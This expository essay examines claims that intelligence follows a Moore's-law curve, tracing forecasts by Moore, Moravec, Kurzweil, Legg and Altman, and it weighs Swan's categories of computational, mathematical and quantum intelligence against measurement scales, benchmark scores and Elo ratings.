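# Moore's-Law Curves for Intelligence, and Whether Computational and Mathematical Intelligence Follow the Same Trend

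## Moore's law and its extension to intelligence

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in 1965. Transistors are tiny electronic switches, and as manufacturers fit more of them on a chip, computing became faster and far cheaper. Writers have since applied the idea to intelligence. Some use charts of computing power to predict when machines will match the human brain. Others hold that intelligence itself doubles at a regular interval. In 2023 the technology theorist Melanie Swan drew a "Moore's Law Curve: Intelligence" that includes computational, mathematical and quantum intelligence. These curves do not all plot the same quantity, and some plot no quantity at all.

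### What Moore counted

In 1965 Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which are chips that hold many electronic components on one piece of silicon. The Computer History Museum's *1965* traces the law to an internal company paper in which he drew a line through five points, covering the years 1959 to 1964. The quantity on that line was a slightly odd one, as Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained. It was the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. A chip with few components wastes its silicon and its packaging. A chip with too many probably has a defect somewhere, and the manufacturer has to throw it away. Between the two lies a cheapest size, which in 1965 was about 50 components. Moore reported that the cheapest size had grown by "roughly a factor of two per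 year" and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. That would bring it to 65,000 components in 1975. (The figure is close to 2¹⁶, or sixteen yearly doublings starting from a single transistor in 1959.)

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, checked his earlier forecast and found that the yearly doubling had roughly held. He then broke down the growth since 1959 by cause. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first planar transistor, and finer lines had let designers pack components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave less of the surface to isolation and wiring and more to working components. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, but he thought cleverness could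 add at most another factor of four, because the best designs were already near the densest packing possible. He therefore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The revision shows why people could test the law. Anyone can count components, and Moore named an interval, so a wrong forecast would have been obvious within a few years. He also knew enough about the causes to say which of them was running out. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* finds that transistor counts kept to the two-year doubling for more than half a century. Kressel, writing for the OECD, calls the law "an observation rather than a physical law" and judges that the long run of gains in density is now ending.

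Moore never gave the 18-month doubling time that many people quote. The investor Steve Jurvetson, writing on steve.blog, thinks it is a blend of the 1965 and 1975 rates. The figure matters here only because it also appears in claims about intelligence.

### Exponential growth, logarithmic plots and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T). In a decade, it grows 32-fold with a doubling time of two years and 1,024-fold with Moore's first interval of one year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a single year. Small differences in T produce large differences in growth over time. Our World in Data puts the doubling time for the computing capacity of personal computers at 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, compared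 with two years for transistor counts. Over those 34 years, the faster rate gives growth of nearly 7 million-fold and the slower one about 130,000-fold.

On an ordinary chart, steady exponential growth looks flat and then shoots up, even though the growth rate never changes. As Jurvetson points out on steve.blog, yearly doubling multiplies a quantity about a thousandfold in any ten years, so everything before the last decade looks flat, whichever year the chart ends in. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is shrinking, and if it bends downwards, growth is slowing.

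Single technologies usually follow an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears a ceiling. The standard formula is the logistic function, N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, so nobody can tell from the early data alone where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Moore's "cleverness" factor was close to its ceiling in 1975, but chips kept improving because the other two factors were not close to theirs.

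Ray Kurzweil generalized this pattern. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each method of computing gives exponential growth until its potential is used up, and that another method then takes over. He counted the integrated circuits described by Moore's law as the fifth method, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors. A chain of such S-curves can look like one long exponential, but it continues only if someone invents the next method before the current one reaches its limits.

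### From chips to brains

Forecasting machine intelligence from computing power requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. He estimated that a human retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling up by that factor gave Moravec 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

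Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check is weak.

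The other half of the forecast was a chart of the MIPS that $1,000 would buy, for machines from 1900 to 1997, on a logarithmic axis. The line bent upwards because computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and apparently every 12 months by the late 1990s. Moravec chose price because the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his figure for the brain, and he did not expect anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any human can do. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he extended the line to predict that this would happen in the 2020s.

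In a short memoir, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled estimating the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second in the early 1970s by counting switching events, at 10¹³ in the mid-1980s by scaling up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons, and at 10¹⁴ in the 1990s by scaling it up by volume. A hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, so if computing power doubles every year, it moves the forecast date by less than seven years. This is a large part of the method's appeal, since even a very rough guess about the brain gives a fairly definite decade.

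Projections of computing power don't account for anything else that AI might lack. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI research, held that the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. If he was right, the chart doesn't track what was holding AI back. Moravec answered that the performance of AI machines had tended to improve as fast as researchers' hardware did. His evidence came from thirty years of computer vision. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 10 MIPS a complicated grey patch, and with 100 MIPS a road, and he expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. This is good practical evidence, but while the computing rises tenfold at each step, the tasks are only ranked by difficulty, so the list doesn't show whether following a road takes twice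 the intelligence of following a line or ten times.

Kurzweil drew much the same chart with 49 machines and found the same upward bend, with doublings every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he derived the growth from two assumptions. The first is that computing power per unit cost, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, W. The second is that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where c₁ and c₂ are constants, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is exponential growth. If the resources society puts into computing also grow exponentially, the exponent itself grows exponentially, which accounts for the bend.

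Every variable in the model concerns computing. Kurzweil then set one human brain equal to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, which meant that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing around 2023. He concluded that "nonbiological intelligence" would be billions of times more powerful than the biological kind before the middle of the century. This conclusion switches from calculations to intelligence, and his figure for the brain is the only link between the two. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* likewise reconstructs his best-known prediction, a "singularity" of extremely rapid technological change in 2045, as an extension of the hardware trend combined with a guess about how much machine computing it would take to disrupt human society.

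Kurzweil wrote in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008) that processing power is a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence and that the software matters more. He expected the software to come largely from copying the brain, and he expected brain scanning to improve exponentially too.

Shane Legg, a researcher in London who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, separated the two questions more clearly. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December, plotted fifty years of speeds for the world's fastest supercomputers, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test that involves solving large systems of equations. He predicted about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. But he wrote that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the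 right algorithms. His probability distribution for when AI would reach roughly human level peaked at 2025, with an average of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He based this forecast on his reading of neuroscience and machine learning as well as on the hardware.

The dates in Legg's post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, do not follow from the curve in it. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that such a narrow range called for an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both fields had similar estimates, but he granted that this was quite likely a selection effect. He has stayed close to his dates. In a later interview, which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises, he gave even odds that by 2028 an artificial agent would be able to do the cognitive tasks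 that most people typically do.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, extended Moore's law to intelligence. OpenAI had recently released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write. LDCloud's *The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law* (2023) reported that Altman wrote on social media on 26 February 2023 that a new version of Moore's law might soon start, with the amount of intelligence in the universe doubling every 18 months. People who repeat the claim tend to make it more definite than it was. Altman said only that the trend might begin, and he gave no data and no unit for measuring intelligence. A scientist at Meta complained that the statement was so vague that it was unclear even what "intelligence" referred to, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that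 the amount of hype around AI was doubling every 18 months.

### What stands on the vertical axis

All of these people borrowed the shape of Moore's curve. They put quite different things on its vertical axis.

| Version | Vertical axis | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 and 1975 | Components on a chip | A count |
| Moravec and Kurzweil | Computing power for a fixed price | Instructions per second per $1,000 |
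| Legg, 2009 | Speed of the fastest supercomputer | Calculations per second |
| Altman, 2025 | Price of a given level of AI | Dollars |
| Curves of test results | Measured performance | A score, or the length of a task |
| Altman, 2023 | Total intelligence in existence | None |
| Swan, 2023 | A sequence of kinds of intelligence | None |

Even closely related measures of computing can follow different trends. When Moravec first wrote up his estimate, in 1974, the computers available to AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for twenty years, and they stayed there for roughly another fifteen. Over the same period, Moravec recalls, their price fell from about a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. Computing per dollar therefore grew exponentially while the computing power available to an AI researcher stayed flat. Moravec dates the robots' first real successes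 to the 1990s, when the available power finally rose.

In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, which Simon Willison quotes, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, or by half every 3.6 months. His example was the price per token, the small chunk of text by which companies charge for language models. That price fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024, while his rule would give about 30-fold in eighteen months. This claim has a unit, and anyone with old price lists can check it. But it holds the level of ability fixed, so the price could keep falling just as quickly for years even if every company stopped making better models.

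The same essay also describes a relation that is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remark. According to PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing*, Altman's first observation was that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. If that is right, and the resources double every year, intelligence would rise by the same amount each year instead of doubling at regular intervals. Doubling the logarithm of a number requires squaring the number, so doubling the intelligence of a model that used a million units of resources would take a million million units. Altman seems to have accepted this. In his third observation, as The Decoder's *Unlimited genius for all* reports it, he expects the value to society of "linearly increasing intelligence" to grow faster than exponentially.

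The two statements are still compatible, because total intelligence could double without any single model getting smarter. Running twice as many copies of the same model would, in one sense, double the amount of machine intelligence. The 2023 remark is about this total, whereas the ability of the best system is in a different row of the table. There is no agreed way to measure the total. LDCloud suggested computing power, academic papers, patents or stored data as proxies, and the figures it collected show that the growth rate depends heavily on which one is used. The number of AI papers published worldwide took roughly a decade to double after 2010. The computing used to train AI models doubled every 6 months in the first half of that decade, and every 10 months among the largest models after that.

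Measured performance comes closest to what most people mean by a smarter machine. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores can rise without any improvement in hardware. Since September 2024, companies have offered reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, and this kind of training can raise scores on the same chips. Percentage scores also cannot exceed 100%. A model that gets 60% of the answers right cannot double its score, so the curve has to flatten near the top even if models are improving as fast as ever.

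Jurvetson regards Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar as the most important graph ever made. Ross Pantone, a reader of steve.blog, objected to him that exponential growth in operations per dollar does not necessarily mean exponential growth in intelligence, and that some of the techniques that matter most for intelligence reduce the number of operations. Pantone wanted to plot the cost of solving particular problems, with a separate chart for each kind of task. Jurvetson answered that the beauty of the existing chart was that it applied to all computation and would therefore last. I think most engineers would say that both are right about their own chart and disagree about what a chart should be used for. Operations per dollar can be measured through every change of technology because the measure does not depend on what the operations achieve. Pantone's charts would show what they achieve,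 but no single line would cover all computation.

Swan's curve avoids this trade-off because it has no measure. It lists kinds of intelligence in sequence, starting with computational intelligence, for solving problems in formal settings, followed by mathematical intelligence and then quantum intelligence, which concerns the atomic scale. Moore's law could be tested in 1975, and part of it failed, but Swan's sequence can't be tested that way because it has no unit or interval. Until someone specifies what represents each kind of intelligence and how to measure it, neither falling computing prices nor rising test scores can count for or against the sequence.

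## What computational, mathematical and quantum intelligence mean

Swan presented the curve in a talk in July 2023. It runs from classical (ordinary human) intelligence through computational, mathematical, quantum and relativistic intelligence to scale-free intelligence. Two papers from the same year explain most of these terms. *Quantum Intelligence* (Swan and dos Santos, 2023) defines the quantum, relativistic and scale-free kinds, and *Math Agents* (Swan, Kido and colleagues, 2023) describes AI tools for exploring mathematics.

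### Swan's definitions

Swan defines computational intelligence as the ability to learn and solve problems systematically in formal environments, and mathematical intelligence as the ability to learn, solve problems and discover in mathematics. Since mathematics is a formal environment, mathematical intelligence looks like computational intelligence applied to one subject, with discovery added.

What counts as computational intelligence depends on what "formal" means. Swan and colleagues use the word for "a rigorous mathematical approach", but also more generally for "the systematic consideration of a topic". In the strict sense, a formal environment has exact rules, as chess and programming languages do, and a machine can check whether a move or a line of code obeys them. The looser sense covers almost any careful work, including bookkeeping and tax law. Swan and colleagues even hold that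 ordinary language becomes formal when people digitize it, which would mean that every conversation with a chatbot uses computational intelligence. The category is narrow enough to measure only if "formal" is used in the strict sense.

They picture each formal subject as a space of possibilities that people or AI systems explore by tracing new paths. The program space contains every possible program, and the mathematics space contains all possible mathematics. The two spaces seem to overlap, because they list discovering algorithms, as well as proving theorems, among the things AI already does for mathematics, and an algorithm is the core of a program.

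Quantum intelligence has two definitions. Swan and dos Santos first define it as "the capacity to learn and problem-solve at the quantum scale", in accordance with the physical laws and the properties of matter, space and time that hold there. They give gravity as an example of such a law, which is odd because gravity is far too weak to matter between atoms. The quantum scale runs from 10⁻⁹ metres, the width of a few atoms, down to 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the width of a proton. At this scale a particle can be in superposition, a combination of several states at once. Particles can also be entangled, so that measurements on them match more closely than any ordinary shared cause would allow.

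A machine counts as a quantum computer if it computes with superposition and entanglement. Size alone is a poor test of what is quantum. Some leading quantum computers use superconducting circuits vastly larger than an atom, and Swan and dos Santos note that chip designers have been building quantum effects into ordinary semiconductors since the 1960s.

In the other definition, quantum intelligence is a way of thinking that holds several ideas at once "in superposition", sees near and distant connections together, and notices which patterns reinforce or cancel each other. Swan and dos Santos say explicitly that they are not claiming quantum effects in the brain. A detective who keeps three incompatible theories in mind until the evidence arrives might have quantum intelligence in this sense without knowing any physics. Swan and dos Santos propose no test for this ability.

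Relativistic intelligence is learning and problem-solving where gravity noticeably bends space and time. Swan and dos Santos give the example of a spacecraft that must make its own decisions while its clock runs at a different rate from clocks on Earth. Scale-free intelligence is the general capacity to learn and solve problems at any scale and on any physical basis, whether a brain or a chip. Classical, quantum and relativistic intelligence are then versions of this capacity, and Swan and dos Santos suggest that AI systems could offer them as selectable features. That fits badly with a curve of successive technological stages, because a user could switch between the features.

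### Moore's law without a quantity

Swan gave Moore's name to two other sequences in 2023, which help explain what the name means in this work. One is a "Moore's Law Curve of AI Alignment", where alignment means making AI compatible with human values. Swan and dos Santos describe the points on this curve as phases, but they give no dates, and nothing in the sequence doubles. They expect regulation and registries of AI projects in the short term, AI agents that learn human values through internal rewards in the medium term, and "responsible human-AI entities" in the long term.

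The other is a "Moore's Law of Mathematics", for which Swan and colleagues propose two new "entries", the math agent and the mathematical embedding. The math agent is an AI system that finds, checks, solves and maintains bodies of equations. The mathematical embedding turns an equation into a long list of numbers, so that a machine-learning system can process it and place similar equations close together. Neither entry has a numerical value, unlike the points on Moore's plot.

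The figures in *Math Agents* describe the size of one project and don't track change over time. Swan and colleagues extracted 947 equations from ten papers in physics and disease modelling and added 377 genetic variants linked to Alzheimer's and two other diseases of the nervous system. They ran all 1,324 items through four embedding models in two notations, which gave 10,592 embeddings, and plotted them to look for clusters. The plots don't show a trend either, since Swan and colleagues explain that people can't interpret the units on the axes.

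They mention one quantity that one could plot over the years, the number of theorems people have discovered, which they put very roughly at a few million. It would be a poor measure of intelligence, because a computer can print true theorems like "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 2 = 3" all day. Proof length is no better. One of their examples is Marijn Heule's 2018 proof that the whole numbers from 1 to 160, but no further, can be coloured with five colours so that no two numbers and their sum all share a colour. The proof takes up two petabytes, or two million gigabytes, because a computer worked through an enormous number of cases. A mathematician with a better idea might shorten it drastically.

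Even without a claim about a rate, the history of AI doesn't support Swan's order of the kinds of intelligence very well. The Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in 1956, decades before AI could write useful software. A sequence like Swan's can still help people plan research, and Swan may intend it only for that.

### Older and rival meanings

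Engineers had been using the term "computational intelligence" in a different sense for about thirty years before Swan's talk. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection of papers on the field, Zurada, Marks and Robinson (1994) credit the first definition to James Bezdek. In Bezdek's strict sense, a computationally intelligent system works from numerical data and does not rely on knowledge people have written down for it. A program that learns to read handwriting from pixel brightness would qualify, but one that applies a doctor's written rules would belong to artificial intelligence, which uses what Bezdek called "knowledge tidbits".

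The field brought together several methods that imitate nature or human reasoning. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Evolutionary computation varies a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best and repeats. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, so a room can be warm to degree 0.7. *Computational Intelligence*, a guide from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes fuzzy controllers as a way to capture operators' rules of thumb that "resist exact mathematical formulation". Some of the field's typical work therefore falls outside Swan's definition, which requires a strictly formal environment. Chess is a fully formal environment, but Deep Blue relied on search and on chess knowledge from experts, so it falls outside Bezdek's strict definition.

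Zurada and colleagues searched a database of physics and engineering publications and found 7,050 works on computational intelligence in 1991, against 6,540 on artificial intelligence. Only 14% of the AI entries also fell under computational intelligence, which they took as evidence that the two fields were distinct. The counts depend on their choice of search words, and they measure research activity rather than how capable the systems were. The distinction is also harder to apply today, because language models are neural networks, as in Bezdek's computational intelligence, but learn from an enormous amount of written human knowledge. In *What is computational intelligence?*, Bezdek aimed only to start a discussion of the terms that might lead to "rational expectations" about such systems.

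In psychology, Howard Gardner's *Frames of Mind* (1983) lists logical-mathematical intelligence among seven human intelligences. Gardner combined logic and mathematics, whereas Swan separates formal problem-solving in general from mathematics. Gardner also offered criteria for calling an intelligence separate, such as whether brain damage can destroy it and spare the others, and whether some prodigies excel in it alone. Many psychologists doubt that his seven intelligences meet these criteria, partly because people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. But with the criteria, both sides at least know what evidence would count. Swan gives no criteria, though an obvious equivalent for AI is whether a model can be strong in software and weak in mathematics, or the reverse.

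People also use several related terms for quantum intelligence. For Swan and dos Santos, "quantum machine learning" includes running AI methods on quantum computers, using AI methods to study quantum systems, and applying quantum methods to AI problems. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), a physicist and the head of Google's quantum computing laboratory, use "Quantum AI" to mean a synthesis of the two technologies. They hope it will speed up discoveries in fields from molecular biology to quantum gravity and ease machine learning's growing demand for data and computing power. They also raise the far more speculative possibility that it could expand human consciousness if consciousness depends on quantum processes.

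In practice, quantum AI in Spiropulu and Neven's sense needs a quantum computer, while Swan and dos Santos allow their "quantum agents" to run on simulators, including ordinary computers that calculate what a quantum computer would do. Simulation is exact but soon becomes impractical, because a full description of n quantum bits, or qubits, takes 2ⁿ numbers. Thirty qubits need about a billion numbers, and fifty about a million billion.

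### Six test cases

All three of Swan's definitions include learning. The table uses them as written, with "formal" in its strict sense. A model counts as learning if it acquired its skill through training.

| Case | Learns? | Subject matter | Machine | Swan's kinds that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator multiplies two huge numbers | No | Arithmetic | Ordinary | None |
| A proof checker approves a proof | No | Mathematics | Ordinary | None |
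| A model writes a machine-checked proof | Yes | Mathematics | Ordinary | Computational and mathematical |
| A model discovers a new concept | Yes | Mathematics | Ordinary | Mathematical |
| A classical AI designs quantum circuits | Yes | Quantum physics | Ordinary | All three |
| A quantum computer factors a number | No | Arithmetic | Quantum | None |

A calculator program can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers almost instantly, but it follows a fixed procedure and never improves. Swan and dos Santos apply the learning requirement inconsistently, because they class computer algebra systems as "pure" math agents even though these systems typically manipulate equations by fixed rules. In *AI in math and physics* (2025), the physicist Michael Douglas points out that computer algebra once counted as AI and that definitions in this area are "somewhat time dependent". If people stop calling a skill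 intelligent once machines have mastered it, a curve of intelligence loses some of its early points over time.

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It cannot find a proof or judge whether a theorem is interesting. Checking is so mechanical that Heule could use a program to certify all two petabytes of the colouring proof.

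When a model writes a proof for such a checker, computational and mathematical intelligence overlap almost completely, because a formal proof is also a program. Under this equivalence, called the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement corresponds to a data type, and a proof of the statement is a program that produces something of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns them in reverse order. Lean accepts the proof if the function has the right type, and compilers run the same sort of check on ordinary code. Among recent examples, Yang-Hui He (2026), in *AI Mathematician*, lists Josef Urban's 130,000 lines of formal topology, completed in two weeks. That work can be counted as both a large piece of mathematics and a large software project.

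New concepts separate the two kinds better. *AI-assisted Mathematical Discovery* (He, 2025), an earlier talk, distinguished mathematics built bottom-up, as a formal logical system, from mathematics done top-down, as a creative and intuitive art. Proof checking is bottom-up, and spotting conjectures in mathematical data is top-down. A checker can confirm that a definition is well formed, but mathematicians learn whether it was worth making only by using it. Credit for discoveries is also hard to assign. In 2022, He and three colleagues reported an unexpected wave pattern in data on elliptic curves, a family of equations important in number theory. Machine-learning programs had sorted the curves with surprising accuracy, and the researchers found the pattern while looking for the reason. They named it "murmurations", after the movements of starling flocks. The software contributed to the discovery,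 but people recognized that there was something to explain.

A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits. An AI model can design one by proposing a sequence, simulating the outcome, and adjusting the sequence until the outcome matches the target. All of this can run on ordinary chips. The problem concerns quantum behaviour, so the model meets Swan and dos Santos's main definition of quantum intelligence. It also shows computational and mathematical intelligence, because the circuit is a kind of program and its operations are matrices. Swan and dos Santos cite a similar real system, a version of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero that researchers adapted to control quantum systems.

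Factoring on a quantum computer is nearly the opposite case. The standard method, which Peter Shor published in 1994, turns factoring into a search for a repeating cycle. To factor 15, choose a smaller number such as 7 and divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. The quantum computer is needed only to find the length of the cycle, which would take an ordinary computer far too long for a 600-digit number by any known method. The computer does no learning, the problem is one of arithmetic, and the insight behind the method was Shor's. Factoring therefore does not count as quantum intelligence, even though it is the only case that uses a quantum computer and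 an AI on ordinary chips does count.

These results occur because the three terms refer to different kinds of things. "Computational" describes a skill, "mathematical" describes a subject, and "quantum" sometimes describes a subject and sometimes a physical machine. A single system can have all three at once, so they cannot be successive stages of a single progression.

### How to measure each kind

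Researchers can measure aspects of each kind. For computational intelligence, software tasks are the best measure, because a computer can test whether a program works and the tasks range from a one-line fix to months of work. Task length can be measured by the time skilled people need, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Games, logic puzzles and optimization problems with scored answers are useful additions. However, real software work is only partly formal. Customers describe vaguely what they want, and a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

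In mathematics, contest results are the easiest to compare from year to year, because the problems have known answers and people have taken the same tests. They stop being informative once models solve nearly everything. Research problems have no such ceiling, and solving one is stronger evidence of ability. But nobody knows beforehand how hard an open problem is, so a count of solved problems mixes easy ones with very hard ones. A machine-checked proof shows whether a result is correct, but not whether it matters. Discovery, the part of Swan's definition that goes beyond problem-solving, has no accepted scale.

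Quantum intelligence needs two sets of measures, one for hardware and one for learning. For hardware, engineers can measure the number of qubits, how often operations fail, and the longest circuit a machine can run before errors ruin the answer. These are physical quantities, like Moore's component counts, and don't measure whether the machine learns anything. For learning, researchers can compare how many examples or steps a quantum computer needs for a task with how many the best ordinary method needs. The result may change if someone finds a better ordinary method. An ordinary model's skill at designing quantum circuits belongs with the software and mathematics results, because it improves with the model even if no quantum computer has changed.

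If formal proofs count as both software and mathematics, the two curves will rise together partly because they contain the same results. The comparison is cleaner if the software curve covers only ordinary programming tasks and the mathematics curve covers all mathematical work, including formal proofs. Even then, the curves could run in parallel without measuring the same ability, because both sets of scores come from the same models and depend on the same chips and much of the same training.

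## When "twice as intelligent" has a meaning

We can count transistors, so it is clear what it means for one chip to have twice as many as another. Calling one AI model twice as intelligent as another requires a scale on which "twice" has a meaning, and most of the numbers people plot for AI don't come from such a scale.

### Order, steps and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the conclusions their numbers support. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, because each mineral scratches the ones below it. In laboratory tests, the gap between diamond and corundum is far wider than the gap between corundum and topaz, but both are one point on the Mohs scale.

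On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. But a room at 20°C is not twice as hot as a room at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. In Fahrenheit the two rooms are at 68 and 50 degrees, and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.36. A ratio scale has a true zero, as length and transistor counts do. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so it is a ratio scale, and on it the warmer room is about 3.5% hotter.

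A claim about a quantity is meaningful if it stays true on every equally good scale. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number (y = ax), so an object that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit also moves the zero (y = ax + b), so comparisons between temperature differences still hold, but ratios of temperatures do not. An ordinal scale can be relabelled in any way that keeps the order, so even the sizes of its steps are arbitrary.

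| Scale | Example | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness | Model B is better than model A |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Models improved twice as much this year as last year |
| Ratio | Length | Model B is twice as capable as model A |

Altman's remark about intelligence doubling every 18 months therefore needs a ratio scale. A claim that progress is speeding up needs at least an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of steps.

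The scale also has to measure the ability being compared. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses football as an example. Few people would dispute that someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Speed helps footballers too, but a winger who runs twice as fast as another is not twice as good at football.

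### A single number that nobody can compute

Two years before his 2009 forecast, Shane Legg and his doctoral adviser Marcus Hutter proposed a single number for the intelligence of any agent, human or machine. They called it universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any world or game that a program could simulate and that gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum adds up the agent's performance across all such environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth.

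Nobody can calculate K in general. Being sure that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will. Program length also depends on the programming language, so choosing a different language changes the weights and can change which of two agents scores higher.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, Υ, has a true zero, the score of an agent that earns no reward in any environment, so doubling it has a meaning. But the weights it gives to environments add up to at most 1, so Υ has a ceiling, as percentage scores do, and couldn't follow a Moore's-law curve for long even if someone could calculate it.

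### Test scores and Elo ratings

A percentage score is a ratio scale for the number of right answers, but reading it as a ratio of ability is misleading. In 2025 data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's model o3 scored 84% on a mock version of an American high-school mathematics contest, and its later model GPT-5 scored 91%. On FrontierMath, which has much harder problems, o3 scored 10% and GPT-5 scored 27%. Read as ratios of ability, these scores would make GPT-5 either 1.08 or 2.7 times as good at mathematics as o3, depending on the test. Counting mistakes gives a third ratio, because GPT-5 made a little over half as many as o3 on the contest.

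Scores have a floor as well as a ceiling. Epoch AI points out that a really bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Between those limits, the size of a gain depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the test's makers happened to include. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a rise from 30% to 50% on FrontierMath's 300 problems. The 60 newly solved problems might reflect a broad improvement, or they might all be similar and require the same new skill.

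Even the ranking of two models can be doubtful. Suppose one model solves 60% of the easier problems and 5% of the hardest, while another solves 40% and 20%. The test's mix of easier and harder problems then determines which model gets the higher total.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, have a clearer meaning. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, the formula for A's chance of winning, counting a draw as half a win, is

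P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a 64% chance of winning at any level of play, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. The ratings form an interval scale, so the ratio between two ratings has no fixed meaning. A player rated 400 has twice the rating of a player rated 200 and should win at odds of about 3 to 1, but a player rated 2,800 should beat one rated 1,400 at odds of more than 3,000 to 1. Converting each rating S to a "strength" of 10^(S/400) does give a ratio scale, because doubling a player's strength, which takes about 120 Elo points, doubles the odds of beating any given opponent.

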